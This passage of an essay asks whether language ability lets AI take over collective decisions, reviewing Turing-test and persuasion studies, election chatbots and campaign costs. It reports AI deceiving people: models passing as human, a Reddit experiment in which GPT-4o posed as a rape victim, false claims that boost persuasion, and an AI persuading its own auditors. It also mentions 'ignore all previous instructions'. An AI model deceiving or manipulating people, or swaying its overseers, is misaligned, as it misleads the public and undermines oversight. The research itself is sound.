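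Even if AGI were impossible, it wouldn't follow that machines will never rule. Rapaport remarks in passing that a machine that didn't get puns might still inherit the earth. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summarises a separate argument from the book, that every AI application rests on human intentions and so there can be no machine will. This might rule out machines that seize power because they want it, but the town council's LLM could still leave out the letters about the swimming pool without wanting anything.

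### Five minutes with a stranger and a machine

Landgrebe and Smith say that they go a step further than Searle, the philosopher of institutions, did with his Chinese room thought experiment. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules so well that their answers read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anybody could write such rules, so a machine that conversed well enough would count against their claim but not against Searle's.

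In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine. Both witnesses try to seem human, and the interrogator then has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at UC San Diego, ran this test with modern LLMs. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version of the test.

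For the five-minute version, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and the machine at once on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. The machines replied after a short delay so that their speed wouldn't give them away. This produced 1,023 games, typically with eight messages each.

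The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. If interrogators had been guessing at random, ELIZA would have done as well as everything else.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. At 50%, interrogators do no better than chance.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
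|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. The students could ask about campus slang and lunch spots, and most of them still chose the machine over a fellow student. LLaMa's result is weaker evidence, because a model passes if interrogators can't be shown to beat chance, and almost any model could pass in a small enough study. But interrogators in the same study spotted ELIZA easily, so the test could detect at least a crude machine.

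The persona made a large difference. Jones and Bergen told every LLM that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the models mostly lost, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the models "have the ability to appear human-like", but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen think the need for a persona prompt doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions of some kind, and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done better if told to act like introverted 19-year-olds.

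Five minutes isn't long, so the researchers ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each with 205 new participants. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model by then. Interrogators saw nearly three times as many messages and still couldn't pick out the human.

A Finnish team expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in 36 games got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and couldn't decide in the other three. The study was small, but the result met the standard for a pass that the researchers had set beforehand. Speech is still harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used recorded spoken dialogues, human judges gave the right answer about 73% of the time.

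### What a pass measures

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Interrogators who knew a lot about LLMs or often used chatbots did no better at the test.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. So a machine can seem more human than a real person does. Results could also change quickly as people learn what to look for. Few interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but those who did were already more accurate than average.

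*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results only show that AI can be optimised for a very simple version of the test, which humans do badly at too. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably say the same. In 2019, well before any LLM had passed, they wrote that Turing's version wasn't a useful criterion. They wanted spoken dialogue of any length with a machine that could see the other person's face, without that person ever having to make the special effort people make when talking to a machine. No LLM has met that standard in these experiments.

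But their argument applies to typed chat as well as speech. It holds that people's replies are too erratic, and their unstated meanings too inaccessible, for any program to keep up its side of an open-ended conversation. The two authors have also maintained that an intelligent person who chats with an AI will be aware that it is only a machine. Jones and Bergen's participants knew that one of the witnesses was a machine, yet those who met GPT-4.5 with its persona usually misjudged which one. The prediction has failed for short typed conversations with strangers, and nothing in the mathematics explains why it should hold for long spoken ones.

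Typed language is also the kind that matters most for control of collective decisions, since bills, judgments, minutes and residents' letters are all text. LLMs had near-human ability in typed language by 2025. That isn't enough to support Harari's argument, though, because passing for a random stranger is much easier than drafting a treaty, and it doesn't show that a machine can change anybody's mind.

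### Fluent language without thought

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* points out that people now tend to reverse this and assume that whatever is clearly said is clearly thought. That doesn't follow from Tegnér's claim, although it may still be true of a particular machine.

Two well-known papers built on this gap. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they go together in its training data, without reference to meaning. They argued that the output seems coherent because readers are used to finding a mind behind words and supply the meaning themselves. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large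 Language Models* (2024), drew a more careful distinction between formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language so as to produce well-formed sentences, and functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and a sense of what other people are thinking.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic or play chess, so language and thought seem to rely on different parts of the brain. Mahowald and colleagues found that LLMs had become very good at the formal side, while the functional side remained patchy. They thought training on next-word prediction probably wouldn't be enough to fix this, and that developers would need other kinds of training or separate components. Rapaport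 similarly wrote in 2023 that LLMs only seemed able to reason and plan.

These judgements are out of date as descriptions of what models can do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and human experts marked them. The problems are new every year, so the models couldn't simply repeat solutions from their training data, and examiners don't fill in missing steps as a polite conversation partner might. By late 2026, models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which requires them to keep to a goal and correct mistakes along the way. Whether the models understand anything is still disputed. Rapaport (2025), in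 *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that LLMs pass the test but deny that they are intelligent, much as Searle would. Settling that dispute wouldn't change the effect of a decision on the people subject to it, such as the council's residents who lose their swimming pool.

The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up much better than the verdict on the models. Models could write fluently before they could do long pieces of work, which they learned to do largely because developers added the kinds of training that Mahowald and colleagues had said might be necessary, such as rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. GPT-4.5 could pass for a student in early 2025 but couldn't have proved a famous conjecture. So if AI starts to take decisions out of human hands in the next few years, fluency is unlikely to be the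 cause, because AI will already have written well for several years without doing so.

### If AI can already talk, why do people still decide?

Nearly two years after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, voters still remove governments they dislike, and legislatures still reject bills. People have no doubt lost control of some decisions without noticing, as happened with the council's vote on the pool. But if near-human language ability were enough to displace people from collective decisions, we should see more evidence of it by now. Anyone who holds that view has to argue either that the effect takes time or that it also requires something else.

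A delay is possible. Someone who noticed in 1930 that millions had taken up cigarettes and few of them had lung cancer would have been wrong to conclude that smoking was safe. Harari, Harris and Raskin's warning about the US presidential race was also for 2028. But scientists know what smoke does to the lungs in the decades before it kills, so they can explain the delay. For AI, the explanation might be that institutions are slow to buy software, that staff take years to forget how to do the work themselves, or that the public needs time to get used to trusting what an AI says.

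These explanations are plausible, but they all add a condition beyond near-human language ability. If the town loses control only once nobody at the council can do the clerk's job, then the loss results largely from dependence on AI. A council that made somebody write the minutes by hand every other month might avoid it, however eloquent its LLM. There is also a further condition if AI first needs legal standing or has to become much more persuasive than people. Language ability could still be necessary in all these cases.

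The claim that the effect is delayed can also be tested before 2028. If language ability is enough by itself to weaken human control and only needs time, control should already be weaker in the places that have used LLMs longest and most heavily. A council three years into its LLM experiment should respond less to what residents want than a neighbouring council that still employs a human clerk, even if the first council has kept its old skills and checks everything the LLM writes.

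## Experiments pitting AI against expert human persuaders

In the repaired version of Harari's argument, control goes to whoever persuades best. Until recently, there was little sign that this would be AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found essentially no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans, although results varied considerably between studies. In *This House Debates AI*, the open model Llama 3.1 faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, and raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time.

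One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), did find AI more persuasive than humans. The researchers paid some people to do well in a quiz and others to talk them into a particular answer, which might be right or wrong. Quiz takers went along with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68% of the time and with human persuaders 60% of the time. The gap was widest when the persuader was pushing a wrong answer (46% against 35%). But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a bonus to earn, so the study doesn't show whether AI is more persuasive than people who are good at persuading.

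### Debating champions and a £1,000 prize

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The research team was led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned human or AI, without being told which, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between its partners' final ratings and the control group's, in percentage points (pp), adjusted for initial ratings. An effect of 10 pp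 means that someone who would otherwise have ended at 50 ended, on average, at 60.

The researchers gave the humans a good deal of help. The least skilled were 132 workers from Prolific, who could earn an extra £10 by finishing in the top tenth. To find more skilled persuaders, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the ten stances that everyone argued for, and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 a conversation, depending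 on how their effect compared with the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The six AI models, from four companies, had an average effect of about 13 percentage points and outperformed the humans on all ten issues. Among participants who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human seems to have matched the AI models either. The best in the first two experiments, a debater, was an estimated 4 percentage points behind them.

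The canvassers did worse than the debaters despite having far more experience with strangers. But they presumably gained most of that experience by talking to people, and here they had to type. The results are about text, so a good canvasser might do much better on a doorstep.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, 18 canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is shaky because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of about 15p is much more secure. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals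 in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. This seems right, because it is easy to be generous with money one has just been given.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap, first by coaching the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their effect grew by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead went from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp. (These figures compare the debaters only with the AI in the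 same experiment, so the first is larger than the pooled 4.6 pp in the table.)

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore made some of the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, give or take 1.7.

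This is the study's most important result for Harari's argument. If the AI had been winning because it chose its words better than a debating champion, it should have kept some of its lead when it had to use fewer words, but the lead disappeared. The debaters may even have used their words better. The slowed-down AI's conversations had more turns, and multiplying message length by the number of turns gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900.

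The test changed message length and reply speed together, so it can't show which of them matters. A long message that arrives immediately may leave the reader less time to think of objections than a short one that takes a minute and a half to arrive. The models' training had also done little to reward brevity, and developers might be able to train a model that is more persuasive in 50 words than any debater.

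### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think saying more helps the AI persuade because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Its ratings for being enjoyable to talk to fell about half as far, and people found it more human.

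This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Nobody told the persuaders how many claims to make, so the number might only be correlated with what persuaded people, such as seeming to be an expert. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the decisive comparison, between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or they were also doing something else that worked.

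Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried this with four models and found that overall it worked no better than simply telling them to persuade. GPT-4.1 was less persuasive when told to use facts, raising the share of people who took its side by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 under the plain instruction.

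Liu and colleagues suggest a rival explanation, that Claude beat their human persuaders because its wording expressed more conviction. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' transcripts, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and also fewer hedges, and allowing for this didn't reduce its lead. Both explanations could be right, since Liu and colleagues used quiz questions, which have correct answers, and a confident partner might know them.

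The claims account doesn't require the claims to be true, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The proportion of false claims participants heard also had almost no bearing on whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier set of experiments shows where persuasive ability comes from. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, counting people once for each experiment they took part in.

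Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. A change in OpenAI's post-training made a larger difference, 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size.

Instructions also mattered. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which appeals to the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. Personalising the argument, which people have worried about for years, added less than half a point on average.

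The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, which anybody can download, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

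Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, and that about 30% of its claims would be wrong. The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion, because telling a model to make up its facts didn't make it more convincing. A model that has to come up with 25 supporting facts in ten minutes may simply run out of true ones.

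Each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of persuasiveness, with no jump anywhere in the results. One would expect a jump if language ability were a warning mark, though persuasiveness is only one part of the risk. Most of the models could already write fluent English, and they differed in persuasiveness largely because of what their developers and users had trained or told them to do.

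### Ten months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and whether they had talked to an AI or a canvasser no longer made a detectable difference to their donations.

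It is impressive that 14 minutes of typing still had an effect most of a year later, but a 1.9 pp effect gives little control over anyone. How much the decay matters depends on when people decide. An effect of 13 pp could easily settle a town's vote on its swimming pool if the vote took place the morning after everyone had talked to a chatbot. If the vote were the following spring, everyone would need another conversation for the effect to be that large.

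Nobody knows how well that would work. In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence weakened over ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence didn't. But Claude was arguing for wrong answers about half the time, so people had good reason to stop listening. A chatbot that was usually right might keep its influence for longer, and the people relying on it would have less reason to mind that influence.

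The experiments also paid participants for their attention. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world than to the laboratory results, and places current systems' persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The experiments can't settle how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory, because everyone in them had already agreed to talk.

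### Is speed part of language ability?

A defender of Harari could argue that speed is part of using language well. We call people fluent partly because they don't stop to search for words, and an interpreter who needed 90 seconds for each sentence couldn't do the job. Writing 300 relevant words in under a second also takes more than fast typing.

But a debater with ten researchers and a folder of prepared answers could put many more facts into each message without any better English. The experiment didn't allow this, since persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Real campaigns prepare answers in advance all the time. Much of what the AI adds is therefore the work of a research team, done instantly and very cheaply. The AI also draws on a vast knowledge of facts, which Mahowald and colleagues would count as functional competence rather than command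 of a language.

Language ability brought the AI level with some of the best debaters in the world, which is much harder than passing for a stranger in the Turing test. It looks necessary for this kind of influence, since a program that sent 300 words of gibberish every second would persuade nobody. But the AI's lead over experts seems to come from volume and speed. Counting output rate as language ability would save the transfer premise only by changing its meaning. The premise would then be that whoever can produce the largest amount of competent argument gains control, which was already a reason to worry about rich campaigns with large staffs.

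If volume is what matters, the AI's lead should shrink when humans have time to write. Lawyers can spend weeks on a brief, and diplomats can spend years on a treaty. The lead should also shrink when there are few people to persuade. A property developer who needs five votes on a nine-member council can send a good, well-prepared lobbyist to each councillor, but can't do that for 50,000 residents.

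Some evidence points against this prediction. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human users there can take as long as they like over a comment, but the AI accounts did better than about 98% of them. But most of those users weren't experts, and the AI had an advantage over honest people because it could lie about who it was, posing as a rape victim in one case and as a trauma counsellor in another.

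### Who gains from a persuasive AI

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the position the model argued for. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view on raising the minimum wage. The people who wrote the instructions controlled which side the chatbots took, and could have changed it by changing the instructions.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a campaign's persuasive chatbot. They reacted much more to seeing its instructions than to being told it was AI. Without a label, the chatbot shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, which nearly everyone had realised anyway, the shift was 13.1 points. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide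 its aim, and their attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points.

This result weakens the case for Harari's proposal that every AI should have to disclose that it is an AI, which is roughly what European Union law has required of chatbots since August 2026. Under such a rule, people know they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. About half of the attitude change in this experiment disappeared once people knew what the chatbot was for, which suggests that some of the change in the other experiments didn't reflect people's considered aims. Some people may have overcorrected, though, and rejected good arguments because they came from a campaign. Requiring campaigns to publish their chatbots' instructions would help more, but only if somebody checked that the published instructions were the ones actually used.

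The firms that build the models could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these firms can decide which positions their models will argue for. If the most persuasive model refused to defend the swimming pool, its developer would influence the town's decision without knowing about it. The small Llama model limits this power, however. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) stress in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that widely available models can become as persuasive as the big commercial ones. This would help the residents' association defending the pool, but also scammers. If both sides of a dispute have good chatbots, much of their effect may cancel out, and the advantage would go back to whoever can reach more people.

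To gain control through persuasion, an AI would have to argue for something nobody had told it to argue for, without anyone noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with aims of their own could persuade the people who audit them. The experiments don't show that any model would try this, but they do suggest that one could be good at it. Auditors would be exposed to its arguments because their job is to read what it writes, though requiring short answers might limit its influence.

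## Chatbots that argue for candidates, and what it takes to change an election

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI beat debating champions, but changing an election takes much more. Enough people in places where the result is close have to agree to talk to the AI, change their minds, stay convinced until polling day and then vote. Researchers have measured the change of mind much better than any of the other steps.

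### Three elections and a ballot question

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections. Before the 2024 US vote, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot that could search the web, and told it to support a randomly chosen candidate. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again and said how they would vote if the election were that day. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

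The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking to chatbots on opposite sides. None of these three experiments had a neutral group, so each gap combines the effects of both chatbots, and a single conversation accounts for only part of it.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100) | Gap in stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
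| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

Americans moved much less than Canadians or Poles, presumably because almost everybody already had a firm opinion of Trump. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. About 500 people discussed a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, which few of them had probably thought about for long. Among those without a strong view, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for "no". Their opinions on legalising cannabis, a much more familiar question, didn't measurably change. A town referendum on a swimming pool would probably be more like the psychedelics question than the presidential race.

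Some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots were instructed not to use facts or evidence. With these chatbots, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. They could write as fluently as the others, so most of the effect seems to have come from the information in the messages rather than from fluency.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Chatbots on the other side made mistakes too, and one told a voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped. Someone who switched because of that claim might be voting against their considered aims.

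### From a changed mind to a vote

David Rand, a senior author of a study of chatbots that argue for candidates, told AFP that about one in 25 American participants switched their stated vote, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He added that intentions aren't the same as votes. Myers and Rosenbluth explain in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (2025) that "switched" means participants didn't support the chatbot's candidate before the conversation but did afterward, so the switchers may include people who had planned to stay at home or vote for a third party.

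The figures for all participants are lower. Harris's stated vote rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to a chatbot arguing for her, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among people who talked to one arguing for him. These figures are consistent with "one in 25" if that refers only to people who didn't already support the candidate, since roughly half of participants did. A campaign that can't tell its supporters from its opponents would therefore need about twice as many conversations to win over the same number of people.

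The researchers contacted the Americans again more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect had lasted, but that figure is somewhat uncertain. Lin and colleagues got it by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from where they started. That method could also pick up changes the chatbot didn't cause, although the researchers think this unlikely because the first two ratings were only minutes apart. When they directly compared people who had talked to opposite chatbots, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in stated votes for Harris remained, at 3.0 points, but the difference for Trump had disappeared.

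### Persuading people and getting them to act

Elections also depend on turnout, and a chatbot that is good at changing opinions may not be as good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. An LLM spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

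In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points.

How much a version of the chatbot changed people's opinions did not predict how many people it got to sign. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing the least of the eight (16.2 points). Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it more (21.2 points), and letting the model mix all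 the strategies raised it most (23.7 points).

Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, especially when all of them worked about equally well. But another reason to think the two effects differ is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US, where chatbots made a candidate's existing supporters say they were more likely to vote, but had no clear effect on the other side's turnout.

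A campaign could therefore use chatbots to convert opponents or to mobilise supporters. Converting an opponent changes the margin by two votes instead of one, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Mobilising is probably easier, though a petition makes it look easier than it would be in an election. The participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended, whereas a voter might have to remember a chatbot's encouragement for three weeks and then go out to vote.

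### What a persuaded voter costs

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to take part in a paid study. A message's effect on a population depends on how much it moves each person and how many people see it. Ben Tappin, a political scientist who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, thinks researchers have focused on the wrong one of these. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), he argues that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. A popular message can easily reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but hardly any message is a hundred times as persuasive.

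Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both parts. They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. In the second, chatbots were no more persuasive than real campaign ads lasting a minute or less.

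This seems to contradict Myers and Rosenbluth's report that a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a television ad. But that comparison relied on ads from other studies, while Chen and colleagues tested both in the same experiment. They also told their chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, which other experiments have found to be less persuasive than giving facts. A chatbot with better instructions might have beaten the ads.

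They then calculated the cost of reaching people. Advertising through Meta, Facebook's parent company, brought in conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting them through Prolific cost $2.39. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, as the 5-point effect implies, each persuaded voter costs between $48 and $74.

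For ads, they assumed a price of 5 cents per viewing and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings. That comes to $100 per persuaded voter. But ads can reach far more people. The researchers estimated that a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, while talking to every American on Prolific would win only 5,500. Although they assumed that a conversation is 100 times as effective as an ad, the ads would win about four times as many votes because they would reach nearly 400 times as many people.

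The price advantage of chatbots depends heavily on how much Chen and colleagues discounted the effect of ads. People are less attentive to ads at home than in an experiment, so the researchers cut the ads' effect to 1% of what they had measured, but they didn't reduce the chatbots' effect at all. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median expert said 14%. At 14%, persuading a voter with an ad would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots. The researchers had reason to be so cautious, since real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But people who answer an ad to chat with a bot are probably also less attentive than paid participants, and the team's transcripts suggested that they are.

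### Overturning a margin of 100,000 votes

Suppose a candidate is going to lose by 100,000 votes. The candidate could win by persuading 50,001 of the opponent's voters to switch. At Chen and colleagues' prices, that would cost about $2.4 to $3.7 million with chatbots, compared with $5 million with ads. Either sum is small for a large US campaign.

Those prices assume that one conversation in 20 succeeds, which may be too optimistic for a presidential race. Lin and colleagues' American result suggests one in 25, and the campaign would then need 1.25 million conversations. That number changes if some of the switchers change back, or if the other side has chatbots too:

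N = M ÷ (2 × s × p) + R

N is the number of conversations the campaign needs, M is the margin, s is the share of conversations that produce a switch, and p is the share of switches that last until the vote. R is the number of conversations the rival holds, assuming its chatbots are equally persuasive. The costs in the table use Chen and colleagues' range of $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation.

| Assumptions (one conversation in 25 produces a switch) | Conversations | Cost |
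|---|---|---|
| Every switch lasts, no rival chatbots | 1.25 million | $3.0–4.6 million |
| Half the switches last | 2.5 million | $6.0–9.2 million |
| A third of the switches last | 3.75 million | $9.0–13.8 million |
| Every switch lasts, rival holds 625,000 conversations | 1.875 million | $4.5–6.9 million |

The $5 million estimate for ads already allows for five weeks of decay, so on these assumptions a campaign that talked to people a month before the vote would do better to buy ads. The comparison is rough, because the ad estimate comes from policy issues, on which people are easier to persuade. If the rival matched every conversation, the campaign could not close the gap this way. If everyone the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home, each would change the margin by one vote instead of two, and the campaign would need to win over twice as many people.

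A campaign could avoid most of the decay by holding its conversations in the last few days. The speed that helped AI beat the debaters would also let it hold thousands of conversations at once, but people would still have to answer. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages. The campaign would also need those conversations in the right states. In a state with five million adults, the same ad would lead to about 44,000 conversations and fewer than 1,800 switchers.

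### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

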